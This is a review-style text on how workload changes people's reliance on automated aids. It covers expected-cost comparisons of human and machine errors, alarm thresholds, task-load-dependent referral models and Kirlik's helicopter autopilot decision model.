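# How workload changes the decision to rely on automation: models and evidence

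## Switching on, following and checking an aid: the basic terms

Automated systems now do, or offer to do, much of what pilots, drivers and plant operators used to do by hand. The operator can usually leave the system off, ignore its advice or check its work. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have often held that a heavy workload makes operators more likely to rely on automation. Help is worth most to people with too much to do, but they also have the least time to set up the automation, watch it and correct it when necessary.

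Kirlik (1991), in *Acquisition and Production of Skilled Behavior in Dynamic Decision-Making Tasks*, described a helicopter simulation with this problem. One person flies a scout helicopter over a partly forested landscape, looking for cargo and enemy craft, and also commands four other helicopters by typing strings of orders at a terminal. A few of those orders are urgent. When the pilot turns to the keyboard, the scout coasts to a stop. The pilot can switch on an autopilot by placing a cursor on a map and pressing a button, and it steers around the trees to that point. Its top speed is three quarters of what the pilot can reach by hand, and it burns more fuel.

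The autopilot is an *aid*, an automated system that can do, or advise on, a task the operator could also do by hand. *Reliance* is the general term for letting an aid's action or advice replace one's own work. In the helicopter, reliance can take several forms.

### What a person does when relying on an aid

*Switching on* means choosing to hand a task to an aid that can be turned on or off. The pilot does this with the cursor and the button. *Following* means acting in line with the aid's advice or actions. The pilot follows the autopilot when she lets it fly its route and keeps her hands off the stick. *Checking* means looking at the underlying information, or redoing the work, to see whether the aid is right. The pilot checks when she looks up from the keyboard at the terrain or traces the route on the map herself. Not checking is also a form of reliance, and often the one with the most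 at stake.

Switching on an aid, following it and checking it need not go together. A pilot can switch on the autopilot and then watch it constantly, which reduces her manual work but frees none of her attention. She can also check a suggested route, judge it good and follow it. An observer who records only whether she accepted the route cannot distinguish her from a pilot who accepted it without checking.

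Agreement is also an unreliable measure of whether people follow an aid, because they can agree with it without using it. Suppose an aid gives the right yes-or-no answer 90% of the time and a person working alone is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both will be right in 72% of cases and both wrong in 2%, so they will agree 74% of the time even if the person never looks at the aid. To show that people follow an aid, an experimenter needs to know what they would have done without it.

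Some ways of checking an aid take much more effort than others. Patton (2023), in *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, a dissertation that reviews this literature and adds three experiments, counted monitoring an aid separately from using it and agreeing with it. Within monitoring, Patton set apart an experiment in which people had to click to open further information and then make sense of it. That takes much more effort than glancing across a cockpit, and there is no reason to expect a busy person to give up both equally readily.

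The helicopter's autopilot is an *optional aid*, or discretionary automation, which the operator can turn on or off. An *always-on aid*, or static automation, is present whether or not anyone asks for it. For example, a spam filter sorts all the mail, and the owner decides only whether to accept the sorting or look through the spam folder. Kirlik makes a similar distinction between an autopilot and a car's automatic gearbox, which the driver never has to engage.

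Much of what researchers know about reliance comes from always-on aids, and the findings may not apply to optional aids, which the operator has to switch on. *Modeling strategic behavior in human-automation interaction*, the published version of Kirlik's analysis, notes that an optional aid removes some demands on the operator but adds the work of programming, engaging and disengaging it. An operator can rely on an always-on aid without doing anything, but has to engage an optional one first and may not have time to do so.

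### Trust, misuse and disuse

*Trust in Automation*, a widely cited review by Lee and See (2004), distinguishes trust in a machine from reliance on it. It defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person stands to lose by it, and treats reliance as behaviour. Lee and See link the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow.

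Suppose a pilot believes that the autopilot avoids trees, so she trusts it and intends to engage it before her next batch of typing. Then an emergency order comes up, and she starts typing at once with the autopilot still off, though she trusts it as much as before. Lee and See describe this case, in which an operator trusts an aid and intends to use it but has no time to engage it. They also describe the operator who judges that engaging the aid takes more effort than it is worth. Workload can thus keep a pilot from using an autopilot she trusts, or lead her to use one she distrusts because she cannot do everything herself. Across the studies that Patton collected, the average correlation between trust and reliance was only about 0.15, so a trust questionnaire is a poor substitute for a record of what people do.

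In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley named two ways reliance can be wrong for the situation, and the field still uses their terms. *Misuse* is relying on an aid when one should not, and *disuse* is not relying on it when one should. Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours after its navigation system malfunctioned, until it ran aground. For disuse they point to paper mills where some operators rejected the automated controllers and lost much of the benefit.

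Both definitions contain the word "should", so to call a choice misuse or disuse, one has to work out what the better choice would have been, including the time and effort of setting up and checking the aid. If an aid is right 95 times in 100 and the person alone only 70 times in 100, following the aid is the better policy, and doing so is not misuse just because the aid turns out to be wrong on one occasion. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces both faults to a poor choice between automated and manual control, which can come from a wrong estimate of each option's value. Leaving an aid idle is not necessarily disuse either. None of Kirlik's five solo pilots used the autopilot as its designers had planned, and by his analysis many of them may have been right.

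### Kinds of workload

"Workload" is used at least as loosely as "reliance". Longo, Wickens and colleagues (2022), in *Human Mental Workload*, surveyed more than 500 publications and found no universally accepted definition. Rey-Becerra, Tegtmeier and colleagues (2026), in *German version of subjective methods for measuring activation, mental workload, and attention*, report more than 60 definitions. For the question of reliance, separating the demands of the work from how a person experiences them removes most of the confusion.

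*Task load* is the objective demand of the work, such as the number of items to track or of tasks to do at once. It can rise in the task that the aid can take over, as when a denser forest makes the flying harder, or in other tasks, as when the pilot has more orders to type. Load from those other tasks is called *concurrent load*. Typing more orders makes the flying no harder, but it leaves the pilot less attention for it. Patton's example is the same drive under different conditions, which change from a sunny, empty highway to a foggy evening in heavy traffic.

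The two kinds of load affect reliance differently. Making the aided task harder lowers the quality of the person's own work, which is a good reason to rely on the aid unless the aid also performs worse. Concurrent load does not change the person's skill or the aid's reliability, but it leaves less attention for everything, including switching the aid on and checking it. An experiment that raises one kind of load is therefore weak evidence about the effects of the other.

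*Subjective workload* is how demanding the operator says the work is, usually on a rating scale. ISO 10075-1, the international standard on mental workload, makes a similar distinction between the external influences on a person and the strain those influences produce in them. Rey-Becerra and colleagues point out that two people can feel different strain under identical conditions because they differ in ability, experience and ways of coping.

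Workload ratings can also stay the same when the load increases. In one of Patton's experiments, people had to find the hostile ship among 2, 15 or 28 ships on a screen and identify its behaviour. They rated their workload from 1 to 5.

| Ships on screen | Correct identifications | Average workload rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 74% | 2.59 |
| 15 | 56% | 3.15 |
| 28 | 49% | 3.23 |

When the task load rose from 15 ships to 28, accuracy fell by seven points, but the rating hardly changed. Concurrent load can also go unnoticed. Patton cites 2009 work by Horrey and colleagues in which drivers rated driving with a second task as no more difficult than driving alone, although they performed significantly worse.

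Performance is also an unreliable substitute for workload ratings. Patton notes that it tracks workload only once people have run out of spare capacity. Until then, they can meet rising demand by trying harder, so their scores stay near the ceiling. When "high workload" leaves reliance unchanged in an experiment, the interpretation therefore depends on whether workload was high in terms of task demand, people's ratings or their performance. The step from 15 ships to 28 should make little difference to people who turn to an aid because they feel overloaded, but it might matter more to people who do so because they see their results getting worse.

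### Alarms and silence

Many aids only give warnings. Suppose the helicopter also had a detector for ice in the carburettor, which can stop an engine. The detector can fail in two ways. A *miss* is ice with no alarm, and a *false alarm* is an alarm with no ice. The pilot can rely on the detector in two ways. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, and *reliance on silence* is taking no precaution while it is quiet.

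The 2001 experiment *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* raised the possibility that these were separate dimensions of people's trust in a warning system. Meyer built a general analysis on the distinction in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Meyer calls the response to silence "reliance", which is easy to confuse with the general sense of the term. Patton follows Meyer and uses "dependence" for the general sense.

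*Reliability* is the proportion of cases in which an aid is right. A single figure for it does not show how different the two responses are. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 flights, 50 have ice. The detector catches 45 of these and sounds falsely on 95 of the other 950.

| | Ice | No ice |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 45 | 95 (false alarms) |
| Silence | 5 (misses) | 855 |

The detector is right on 900 flights, so its reliability is 90%. But when it sounds, the chance of ice is only 45 in 140, or about 32%. When it is silent, the chance that there is no ice is 855 in 860, or more than 99%. In general, if a hazard is present with probability $p$, and the alarm sounds with probability $h$ when the hazard is there and $f$ when it is not, then

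$$P(\text{hazard} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{p\,h}{p\,h + (1-p)\,f}.$$

When hazards are rare, $p$ is small, and even a modest false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than true ones. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much disuse to false alarms, which commonly lead people to neglect an aid. They add that false alarms often arise because the balance between false alarms and misses was set without considering how rare the hazard was.

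Complying with an alarm interrupts a busy pilot's typing, while relying on silence lets her continue. Heavy workload could easily make her rely more on silence and comply less with alarms, and a measure that combined the two would show no change. Her behaviour also would not reveal its cause, since a pilot who ignores an alarm may think it false or may have had no hand free. *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, a 2016 review, recommends compliance and reliance on silence as measures because they describe observable behaviour and imply nothing about trust.

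### What "workload raises reliance" could mean

With these terms in place, the common saying that workload raises reliance breaks up into three claims, each of which could be true without the others:

- Busy people switch optional aids on more often.
- Busy people follow an aid's advice or action more often.
- Busy people check an aid less.

Researchers can test the claim about switching on only with an optional aid. The claims about following and checking apply to always-on aids, and to optional ones once they are running. Workload may even reduce one kind of reliance and increase another in the same person. A pilot short of time might leave the autopilot off because setting it up takes too long, but hardly check it on a flight where it is already running.

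People often add the stronger claim that workload has this effect whatever the aid's reliability. Patton hypothesizes something similar: under high workload, people will depend on an aid "regardless of trust", because a very difficult task almost forces them to if they are to maintain acceptable performance. But trust differs from reliability, and a person can distrust a good aid. To test the claim about reliability, an experimenter has to vary both workload and the aid's reliability in the same experiment. If workload merely adds to reliance, busy people will rely more on all aids, but still most on the good ones. If workload makes people indifferent to reliability, the gap in reliance between good and bad aids will shrink as workload rises, and the extra reliance on bad aids will be misuse wherever people would have done better by hand.

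## Comparing the expected cost of human and machine errors

Whether relying on an aid is misuse depends on how well the person would have done by hand. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) measures this in gains and losses. For failure detection, *Human versus automation in responding to failures* (Sheridan and Parasuraman, 2000) gives a formula for working out whether it is better to rely on the aid or do the task by hand.

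### The expected-value criterion

Suppose that a person or an aid must judge, again and again, whether an engine has failed. The formula uses these quantities:

- $p$, the *prior probability* of failure, is the proportion of cases in which there really is a failure.
- $m$, the *miss rate*, is the proportion of real failures that the decision maker overlooks.
- $f$, the *false-alarm rate*, is the proportion of normal cases that the decision maker calls failures.
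- $C_M$ and $C_F$ are the costs of one miss and one false alarm.

The prior probability and the costs are the same whoever does the job, but the human and the aid each have their own error rates. A case ends in a miss if there is a failure, which has probability $p$, and the decision maker overlooks it, which has probability $m$. Misses therefore add $p\,m\,C_M$ to the average cost of a case, and by the same reasoning false alarms add $(1-p)\,f\,C_F$. With $a$ for the aid and $h$ for the human, the aid should do the job when

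$$p\,m_a C_M + (1-p)\,f_a C_F \;<\; p\,m_h C_M + (1-p)\,f_h C_F.$$

Sheridan and Parasuraman's method also accounts for the costs and benefits of correct decisions. A failed engine is expensive even if the pilot spots it at once. But the number of failures is the same whether the human or the machine does the job, so this cost cancels out in the comparison. $C_M$ therefore only needs to include the extra cost of missing a failure compared with catching it, and $C_F$ the extra cost of a false alarm compared with correctly doing nothing.

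As an illustration, suppose that one case in 100 is a failure, a miss costs 1,000 and a false alarm costs 10.

| Who decides | Miss rate | False-alarm rate | Cost of misses | Cost of false alarms | Total per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aid | 10% | 5% | 1.000 | 0.495 | 1.495 |
| Rested human | 5% | 2% | 0.500 | 0.198 | 0.698 |
| Busy human | 25% | 2% | 2.500 | 0.198 | 2.698 |

The human should decide for herself when rested and leave the decision to the aid when busy. The two options have the same expected cost when $10\,m_h + 0.198 = 1.495$, which gives a human miss rate $m_h$ of about 13%.

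The aid performs equally well in the rested and busy cases. Only the human's miss rate differs, and that is enough to change which of them should do the job. Relying more on automation under load can therefore be sensible, but this does not mean a busy person should rely on every aid. If this aid missed 30% of failures, its expected cost would be 3.495 per case, and even the busy human should keep the job.

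Human error rates do change enough to matter on this scale, as they did in Patton's experiment with ships on a screen. False alarms can change as well as misses. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the proportion of healthy cases they correctly cleared fell from 82.74% in the early morning to 71.70% in the late morning, so their false-alarm rate rose from about 17% to 28%. However, time of day is not the same as workload.

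If the human's error rates change during the work, a designer cannot permanently assign the job to either the human or the machine. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, argues that the question "who does what" has to become "who does what and when". Airline pilots already change the division of work during a flight. They usually handle both steering and vertical control themselves during takeoff, may leave vertical control to automation as they climb, often hand over both in cruise, and may take one back for the descent.

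### Limiting cases and other criteria

Rearranging the inequality shows when the prior probability and the costs matter:

$$p\,C_M\,(m_h - m_a) \;>\; (1-p)\,C_F\,(f_a - f_h).$$

The left side is what the aid saves by missing fewer failures, and the right side is what it loses by raising more false alarms. A party with both the lower miss rate and the lower false-alarm rate should do the job whatever the costs are, and the rested human has both. The busy human misses more failures than the aid but raises fewer false alarms, so whether she should keep the job depends on how common failures are. With the costs in the example, she should keep it if fewer than about one case in 500 is a failure, because the aid's extra false alarms then cost more than her extra misses.

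When failures are even rarer, never responding may have a lower expected cost than relying on either the human or the aid. At one failure in 10,000 cases, the expected cost per case is 0.1 for never responding, about 0.2 for the rested human and about 0.5 for the aid. If a miss is catastrophic and failures are not too rare, false alarms add little to the expected cost, and the choice between the human and the aid depends mainly on their miss rates.

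If a miss and a false alarm cost the same, the formula reduces to the overall error rate, and reliability alone determines the better choice. Dzindolet and colleagues describe experiments close to this case. Students looked at about 200 slides of terrain, each for three quarters of a second, and reported whether a soldier was present. They then chose whether to be paid for their own answers or an aid's on ten random trials, at 50 cents in cafeteria coupons per correct answer. Even among those who had learned that the aid had done far better than they had, 81% chose their own answers, so people may not make the choice the formula favors.

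Sheridan and Parasuraman also discuss criteria other than expected value. One general alternative, for a designer who has no good estimate of $p$, is to guard against the worst case by comparing the highest average cost that each party could produce at any value of $p$. In the example, the cost is highest when every case is a failure, so only miss rates count, and the job should pass to the aid once the human's miss rate exceeds 10%, rather than 13%. Another alternative is to set a maximum miss rate and choose the party with the fewest false alarms among those that meet it. With a limit of 8%, only the rested human would qualify, and the right response to a heavy load would be to reduce it.

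An accurate decision is also of little use if it comes too late. Inagaki analysed an engine failure during takeoff, when the pilot has only one or two seconds to notice the alert, judge the situation, decide whether to abort and begin to slow the aircraft. In his model, the alert can be false and the pilot can misread it. He found that automation is the better choice when a human cannot respond effectively in the time available, and that human control is better otherwise. A pilot who is busy with another task has even less time, so workload can make her miss a decision she would otherwise have got right.

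### Effort and supervision

The criterion includes the loss from errors but not the effort of avoiding them. In the example, the rested human's expected loss is 0.797 lower per case than the aid's. If each judgement takes her 20 seconds, and she could prevent a loss of more than about 0.04 per second by spending that time on her other tasks, she should hand the job to the aid even though she is better at it. The *price of attention* is the loss in her other tasks for each second she spends on this one. Concurrent load raises it, so a higher load can make the aid the better choice even before it increases her errors.

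Handing over the job frees less than 20 seconds, because she still has to switch on the aid and perhaps check it. If that takes five seconds per case, handing it over is better only when the value of a second exceeds about 0.053. Inagaki quotes the engineer William Rouse's remark that a person with enough capacity left to instruct and monitor an aid could probably do the task with little or no help.

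Kaliardos and Hansman (1999) report in *Semi-Structured Decision Processes* that formulas for dividing work between people and machines have had little success in practice, among other reasons because designers can rarely define what is best for a whole system and because human thinking is hard to model. They also point out that the best choice for each task need not be the best for the whole system. People who only monitor automation can lose track of what is happening, which becomes critical when they have to step in. Giving the aid the job may therefore raise $m_h$, in which case the human's error rate from before the handover will understate how often she errs as a backup.

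The criterion is still useful because it shows which numbers the choice depends on. It works best for a narrow, repeated judgement where someone can measure those numbers, and is much less useful for designing a cockpit.

### When the human and the aid decide together

The formula also assumes that one party decides alone, but often an aid raises an alert and a person then checks the evidence before acting. In *Systems with Human Monitors*, Sorkin and Woods (1985) analysed this arrangement, which they found in automated factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms. In their model, the human and the aid each receive noisy evidence about the same process, and the noise is partly shared. The aid sounds an alert when its evidence passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms.

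Designers usually set an aid's threshold so that the aid performs as well as possible by itself. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting does not give the best performance for the human and the aid together. Their joint performance depends heavily on how the human monitors, and a poor combination can confine the system to a narrow range of detection and error rates.

The earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose the human checks only the cases where the aid raises an alarm, acts only if she agrees, and makes errors independently of the aid. She then fails to act on a failure if either of them misses it, but acts on a normal case only if both mistake it for a failure. The table compares the original aid with the same kind of aid at a lower threshold, where it misses only 2% of failures but raises false alarms in 20% of normal cases.

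| Aid's threshold | Alerts per 1,000 cases | Cost per case, aid alone | With a rested human checking | With a busy human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (10% misses, 5% false alarms) | 59 | 1.495 | 1.460 | 3.260 |
| Low (2% misses, 20% false alarms) | 208 | 2.180 | 0.730 | 2.690 |

The aid with the low threshold is clearly worse by itself, but when paired with a rested human, it halves the expected cost. This is because she filters out nearly all of its false alarms but could never catch a failure that the aid did not flag. The pair's expected cost is almost as low as if she inspected every case herself (0.698), although she inspects only a fifth of them.

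The best arrangement is different when the operator is busy. If she misses a quarter of the failures she is shown, her checking does more harm than good, and acting on every alert from the high-threshold aid would be better. The low threshold may itself make her busy, since it gives her three and a half times as many alerts. Sorkin and Woods therefore recommend setting the aid's threshold according to the operator's workload, and they expect large gains from doing so.

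The figures in the table would change if the same noise affected both the human and the aid, because the human would then confirm more of the aid's false alarms. They would also change if she required less evidence to act after an alert, as she should, because a failure is much more likely once the aid has sounded.

### When accuracy depends on how many cases the aid refers

In Sorkin and Woods's arrangement, the aid's threshold affects the human's workload. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) models a human whose accuracy depends on this workload. The aid examines a batch of cases, such as objects on a radar screen that may be hostile. It labels some itself and refers the others to the human, whose decision is final. Because the aid determines who decides each case, the model describes how to divide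 the work well but does not predict when people will rely on an aid.

The model assumes that the cases are independent and that the human's miss and false-alarm rates depend on $w$, the number of cases referred to her. It also assumes that she judges each case without seeing the aid's evidence or inferring anything from the referral. Kaza and colleagues justify this by her limited time.

For each case $k$, the aid calculates a probability $p_k$ that the object is hostile. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected cost of letting the aid choose the better label is

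$$A(p_k) = \min\{\,p_k C_M,\; (1-p_k)\,C_F\,\},$$

and the expected cost of referring the case is

$$H(p_k, w) = c_r + p_k\, m_h(w)\, C_M + (1-p_k)\, f_h(w)\, C_F,$$

where $c_r$ is a fixed cost per referral. The second expression is the human side of Sheridan and Parasuraman's comparison with two changes. The probability of failure is now specific to the case, and the human's error rates vary with her load. The difference, $R(p_k, w) = A(p_k) - H(p_k, w)$, is the *referral index*, the expected saving from passing on that case.

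Suppose a miss costs 12, a false alarm costs 8, and referring a case to the human adds no cost. The human misses 13% of hostile objects and raises false alarms on 4.6% of the others. If an object has a 50% chance of being hostile, the aid's best choice is to label it hostile, at an expected cost of 4. The human's decision has an expected cost of about 0.96, so referral saves about 3. If the aid is 98% sure that an object is harmless, the expected cost is 0.24 for its own label and 0.39 for the human's decision, so the aid should keep the case.

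For each possible load $w$, the aid calculates the index of every case, picks the $w$ cases with the highest values and adds up the savings. It then chooses the $w$ with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues proved that this policy minimises expected cost. Each additional case makes the human less accurate on all the others, so the aid cannot refer every case that looks worth referring.

Kaza and colleagues tested the policy first in simulation and then with people. In the simulations, it cost at least 15% less than a "blind" policy, which referred a fixed number of randomly chosen cases. A version that referred a fixed number of well-chosen cases did almost as well as the full policy. Most of the benefit therefore came from choosing the right cases rather than from adjusting the load from batch to batch, though the best load varied little in these simulations.

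In the first experiment with people, 28 participants classified objects on a simulated radar screen in two-minute rounds, with 6, 9, 12 or 15 objects per round. They clicked on an object to see its speed, altitude and other details, then used a decision tree to label it. A participant who followed the tree perfectly would identify 87% of hostile objects and mislabel 4.6% of the others as hostile. When time ran out, the computer labelled the remaining objects at random.

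Kaza and colleagues found that a simple model came within 0.1 of the measured rates. It assumes that people take 12 seconds per object and finish ten, and that the rest are classified at random. With 15 objects, this model gives a detection rate of about 75% and a false-alarm rate of about 20%. The aid in the second experiment achieved 81% and 18%, so at that load the human would be slightly worse. But if the aid had classified the unfinished objects at its usual accuracy, the combined rates would have been about 85% and 9%. The apparent loss of human accuracy therefore comes largely from unfinished objects and how they are classified, and is little evidence of whether people judge worse under pressure. The researchers also discarded the data of ten participants who completed less than 55% of their tasks, who may have been the people most affected by load.

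The second experiment compared the two policies on 12 batches of 30 objects, with 14 valid participants. The blind policy always referred seven objects, and the optimal policy rarely referred more than nine. The optimal policy had a lower average cost, and the difference was very unlikely to be due to chance ($t = 25.61$ with 13 degrees of freedom). The experiment is good evidence for referring the cases where the aid is unsure. It does not show how much a designer gains by allowing for load, because both policies used the measured effect of load on accuracy to decide how many objects to refer.

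Later models allow for load that builds up over time. Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, model human accuracy as rising during a warm-up and then declining with the number of cases referred so far. In one of their curves, accuracy rises from 80% to 95% and then falls towards 50%. Referring a case now can therefore make the human less accurate on a harder case later. Mou and colleagues' system estimates the human's current accuracy from her recent record on the cases it has passed to her, without assuming a particular curve. It refers a case when she is at least as likely as the aid to be right. Both groups tested their methods on simulated humans, so the results show what a system could gain if people tired in these ways.

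Load can also change the best policy even when it doesn't affect human accuracy. *Operating Imperfect AI* (2026) models human review as a queue, and refers a case only if the risk avoided exceeds the reviewer's fee plus the cost of the added congestion. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) derives a similar rule for questions that a language model can answer itself or refer to experts. If an error costs $c_e$ and one more referral costs $M$, including the delays it causes later, the system should refer a question only when the model's chance of being right is below $1 - M/c_e$. With an error cost of 100 and a referral cost of 10, that threshold is 90%. If a backlog raised the referral cost to 30, the threshold would fall to 70%, and the system would accept answers with a 70% to 90% chance of being right instead of referring those questions to experts.

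## The cost of switching an aid on and off

The expected-value criterion counts the time it takes to hand over a job as a small deduction from the time the aid saves. With an optional aid, handing over the job can take more time than the aid saves. Kirlik gives the example of multiplying 28 by 34. A computer can do it millions of times faster than a person, but someone who first had to write the program would finish sooner by hand.

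### What the helicopter crews did

In Kirlik's simulation, each mission lasted 30 minutes. Crews scored points by engaging enemy craft and by finding cargo and bringing it home. Five of the ten crews had two people, one to fly and one to type. The analysis covers only the five people who did both jobs alone, because the pilots in the two-person crews had no typing to interrupt them.

The experimenters expected these solo pilots to fly by hand, switch on the autopilot before each typing session and take back control afterwards. That way, the scout would fly at its best speed and fuel consumption most of the time and keep moving during the typing. None of the five did this. Two used the autopilot almost all the time, and one flew almost entirely by hand. The other two used both modes a good deal, but were no more likely to have the autopilot on while typing than at other times.

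A possible reason is that a pilot needed 5 to 10 seconds to engage the autopilot, and a typing session lasted only 5 to 15 seconds. In the worst case, the pilot would spend 10 seconds setting up an autopilot that then flew for 5 seconds. In an emergency, any delay in typing also made the crew more likely to lose the use of a helicopter for the rest of the mission.

### A model of the pilot's choice

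To find out what the pilots should have done, Kirlik modelled their problem as a *Markov decision process*, a standard way to analyse repeated choices whose effects carry over to later ones. The system is always in one of several *states*, and in each state the decision maker picks an *action*. The action determines the reward per second, the average time spent in that state, and the next state. A *policy* specifies one action for every state. "Markov" means that the present state contains everything from the past that matters to the choice.

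The helicopter model has four states, because the pilot either has something to type or does not, and the autopilot is either on or off. The state must include the autopilot's status because turning it on takes several seconds, while leaving it on takes no effort. In each state the pilot can choose manual control or the autopilot. The table shows the reward per second for each choice, where one unit is the reward for one second of the autopilot flying the scout.

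| State | If the pilot chooses manual control | If the pilot chooses the autopilot |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot off, nothing to type | Flies by hand and earns $M$ | Sets up the autopilot and earns 0 |
| Autopilot on, nothing to type | Turns off the autopilot and earns 0 | Lets the autopilot fly and earns 1 |
| Autopilot off, typing needed | Types while the scout stands still and earns 0 | Sets up the autopilot while the typing waits and loses $P$ |
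| Autopilot on, typing needed | Turns off the autopilot and earns 0 | Types while the autopilot flies and earns 1 |

The model has six parameters:

- $M$ is how well the pilot flies by hand compared with the autopilot. At $M = 1.4$, manual flying earns 40% more per second.
- $t$ is the time it takes to set up and engage the autopilot.
- $d$ is the time it takes to turn it off.
- $N$ is the average time from the end of one typing session until the next is needed.
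- $L$ is the average length of a typing session.
- $P$ is the penalty for each second that typing has to wait.

Kirlik fixed three of these at values close to those in the laboratory: 40 seconds between typing sessions, 10 seconds per session and one second to turn off the autopilot. He varied the other three, with setup times from half a second to 10 seconds. The real autopilot took about eight seconds to set up. He estimated that $M$ could be at most about 2, for a pilot who always flew at full speed, because the autopilot was slower and used twice as much fuel.

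Two actions in each of four states give 16 possible policies. To find the best one for each set of values, Kirlik used an algorithm that starts from any policy, calculates its long-run earnings, changes each action that could be improved, and repeats until nothing changes. Four policies came out best somewhere:

- Always use the autopilot.
- Always fly by hand, and let the scout stand still during typing.
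- Switch back and forth, with the autopilot on during typing and off otherwise. This was the designers' plan.
- Fly by hand until the first typing session, then leave the autopilot on for the rest of the mission.

A pilot who flies no better than the autopilot should leave it on, whatever the other values are. A better pilot should switch back and forth if setup is quick and the typing can wait. If setup is slow or the typing is urgent, a much better pilot should always fly by hand. A slightly better pilot may gain by flying by hand until the first typing session, but should leave the autopilot on from then on. Over a long mission, this policy does as well as using the autopilot throughout.

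With $M = 1.4$ and no penalty for delay, Kirlik found that switching back and forth earns 1.3 units per second if setup takes one second. If setup takes more than seven seconds, always flying by hand is better, but earns only 1.1 units per second. The slower setup reduces the crew's earnings by 12% (15% if calculated from the rounded figures), even though the autopilot flies just as well.

### Why slow setup and urgent typing rule out switching

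The long-run earnings of each policy follow from simple arithmetic on Kirlik's parameters. Always using the autopilot earns 1 unit per second. Always flying by hand earns $M$, but only between typing sessions, so its average is

$$\frac{M N}{N + L}.$$

A pilot who switches back and forth earns $M$ per second for $N$ seconds, loses $P$ per second for $t$ seconds of setup, earns 1 per second for $L$ seconds of typing, and earns nothing while turning the autopilot off. The average is

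$$\frac{M N + L - P t}{N + L + t + d}.$$

With $M = 1.4$, a one-second setup and no penalty, the rate is 66 units in 52 seconds, or about 1.27 units per second, which matches Kirlik's rounded figure of 1.3.

Comparing the three averages shows that switching back and forth can be the best policy only if

$$L > (1 + P)\,t + d.$$

The left side is what the autopilot earns during one typing session. To get it, the pilot gives up $t + d$ seconds of flying and incurs a penalty of $P t$. Each of those seconds is worth at least one unit, because the pilot could earn that much by leaving the autopilot on. The condition applies regardless of the pilot's skill or how often the typing comes.

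A typing session of five seconds can therefore never justify a setup of five seconds or more. With the average session of 10 seconds and the typical setup of eight, switching can be worthwhile only if $P$ is below 0.125, that is, if a second's delay in typing loses less than an eighth of what the autopilot gains in a second. In the most favourable case, with a setup of five seconds and a typing session of 15, $P$ could be as high as 1.8.

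The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the pilot's skill also matters. The table shows how short the setup must be for switching back and forth to be the best policy when the other parameters are at Kirlik's values.

| Manual skill $M$ | Setup limit, typing can wait ($P = 0$) | Setup limit, $P = 2$ | Setup limit, $P = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 3.0 seconds | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 1.25 | 9.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
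| 1.4 | 7.9 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 2.0 | 5.3 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The limit on setup time is strict for pilots at both ends of the scale. A pilot with $M = 1.1$ gains so little from flying by hand that turning the autopilot off is rarely worthwhile. A pilot with $M = 2$ could fly very productively by hand during the seconds spent on setup. Urgency lowers the limit for everyone. Kirlik, who tested setup times in half-second steps, found that at $P = 5$ switching was best only when setup took one second or less.

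### How workload changes the best policy

Workload enters the model mainly as concurrent load: the typing can come more often, take longer or be more urgent.

More frequent typing favours leaving the autopilot on. Always flying by hand earns $M$ times the share of time that is free from typing, and always using the autopilot earns 1. The autopilot is therefore better when the free share is below $1/M$, which is about 71% for a pilot with $M = 1.4$. If 10-second typing sessions are separated by 40-second gaps, 80% of the time is free and flying by hand earns 1.12. If the gaps are 10 seconds, only half the time is free and it earns 0.70.

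The next table extends this arithmetic to switching back and forth, again with $M = 1.4$, 10-second typing sessions and no penalty for delay. Earnings are in units per second.

| Time between typing sessions | Share of time free | Always manual | Always autopilot | Switching, 1-second setup | Switching, 8-second setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 seconds | 91% | 1.27 | 1.00 | 1.34 | 1.26 |
| 40 | 80% | 1.12 | 1.00 | 1.27 | 1.12 |
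| 25 | 71% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 50% | 0.70 | 1.00 | 1.09 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 33% | 0.47 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

With a quick setup, the pilot should switch back and forth at almost every level of load. The autopilot runs for 19% of the time when typing sessions are 40 seconds apart and 45% when they are 10 seconds apart, so reliance rises gradually with workload. With the slow setup, switching is the best policy only when sessions are between about 23 and 38 seconds apart, and even then the pilot gains very little from it. A pilot whose autopilot is slow to set up should therefore go from hardly ever using it to using it all the time within a fairly narrow range of load.

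Researchers who record, second by second, whether a pilot is typing and whether the autopilot is on could miss an effect of workload. If one pilot flies a quiet mission and another a busy one, and both always choose the best policy for a slow autopilot, neither pilot's record would show a connection between typing and autopilot use. The effect of workload would appear only when the missions are compared. A lack of switching during typing, as in Kirlik's data, is therefore not evidence that workload doesn't affect the use of an aid.

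If a mission has quiet and busy periods, a pilot who can see a busy period coming can also set up the autopilot once beforehand and use it throughout. Suppose a pilot with $M = 1.4$ is about to go from typing every 40 seconds to typing every 10. Setting up the autopilot in advance and turning it off later takes nine seconds, in which the pilot would otherwise have earned about 10 units. During the busy period, the pilot earns 0.30 units per second more with the autopilot than by flying by hand. Using the autopilot is therefore worthwhile if the busy period lasts longer than about 34 seconds, provided that no typing has to wait for the setup.

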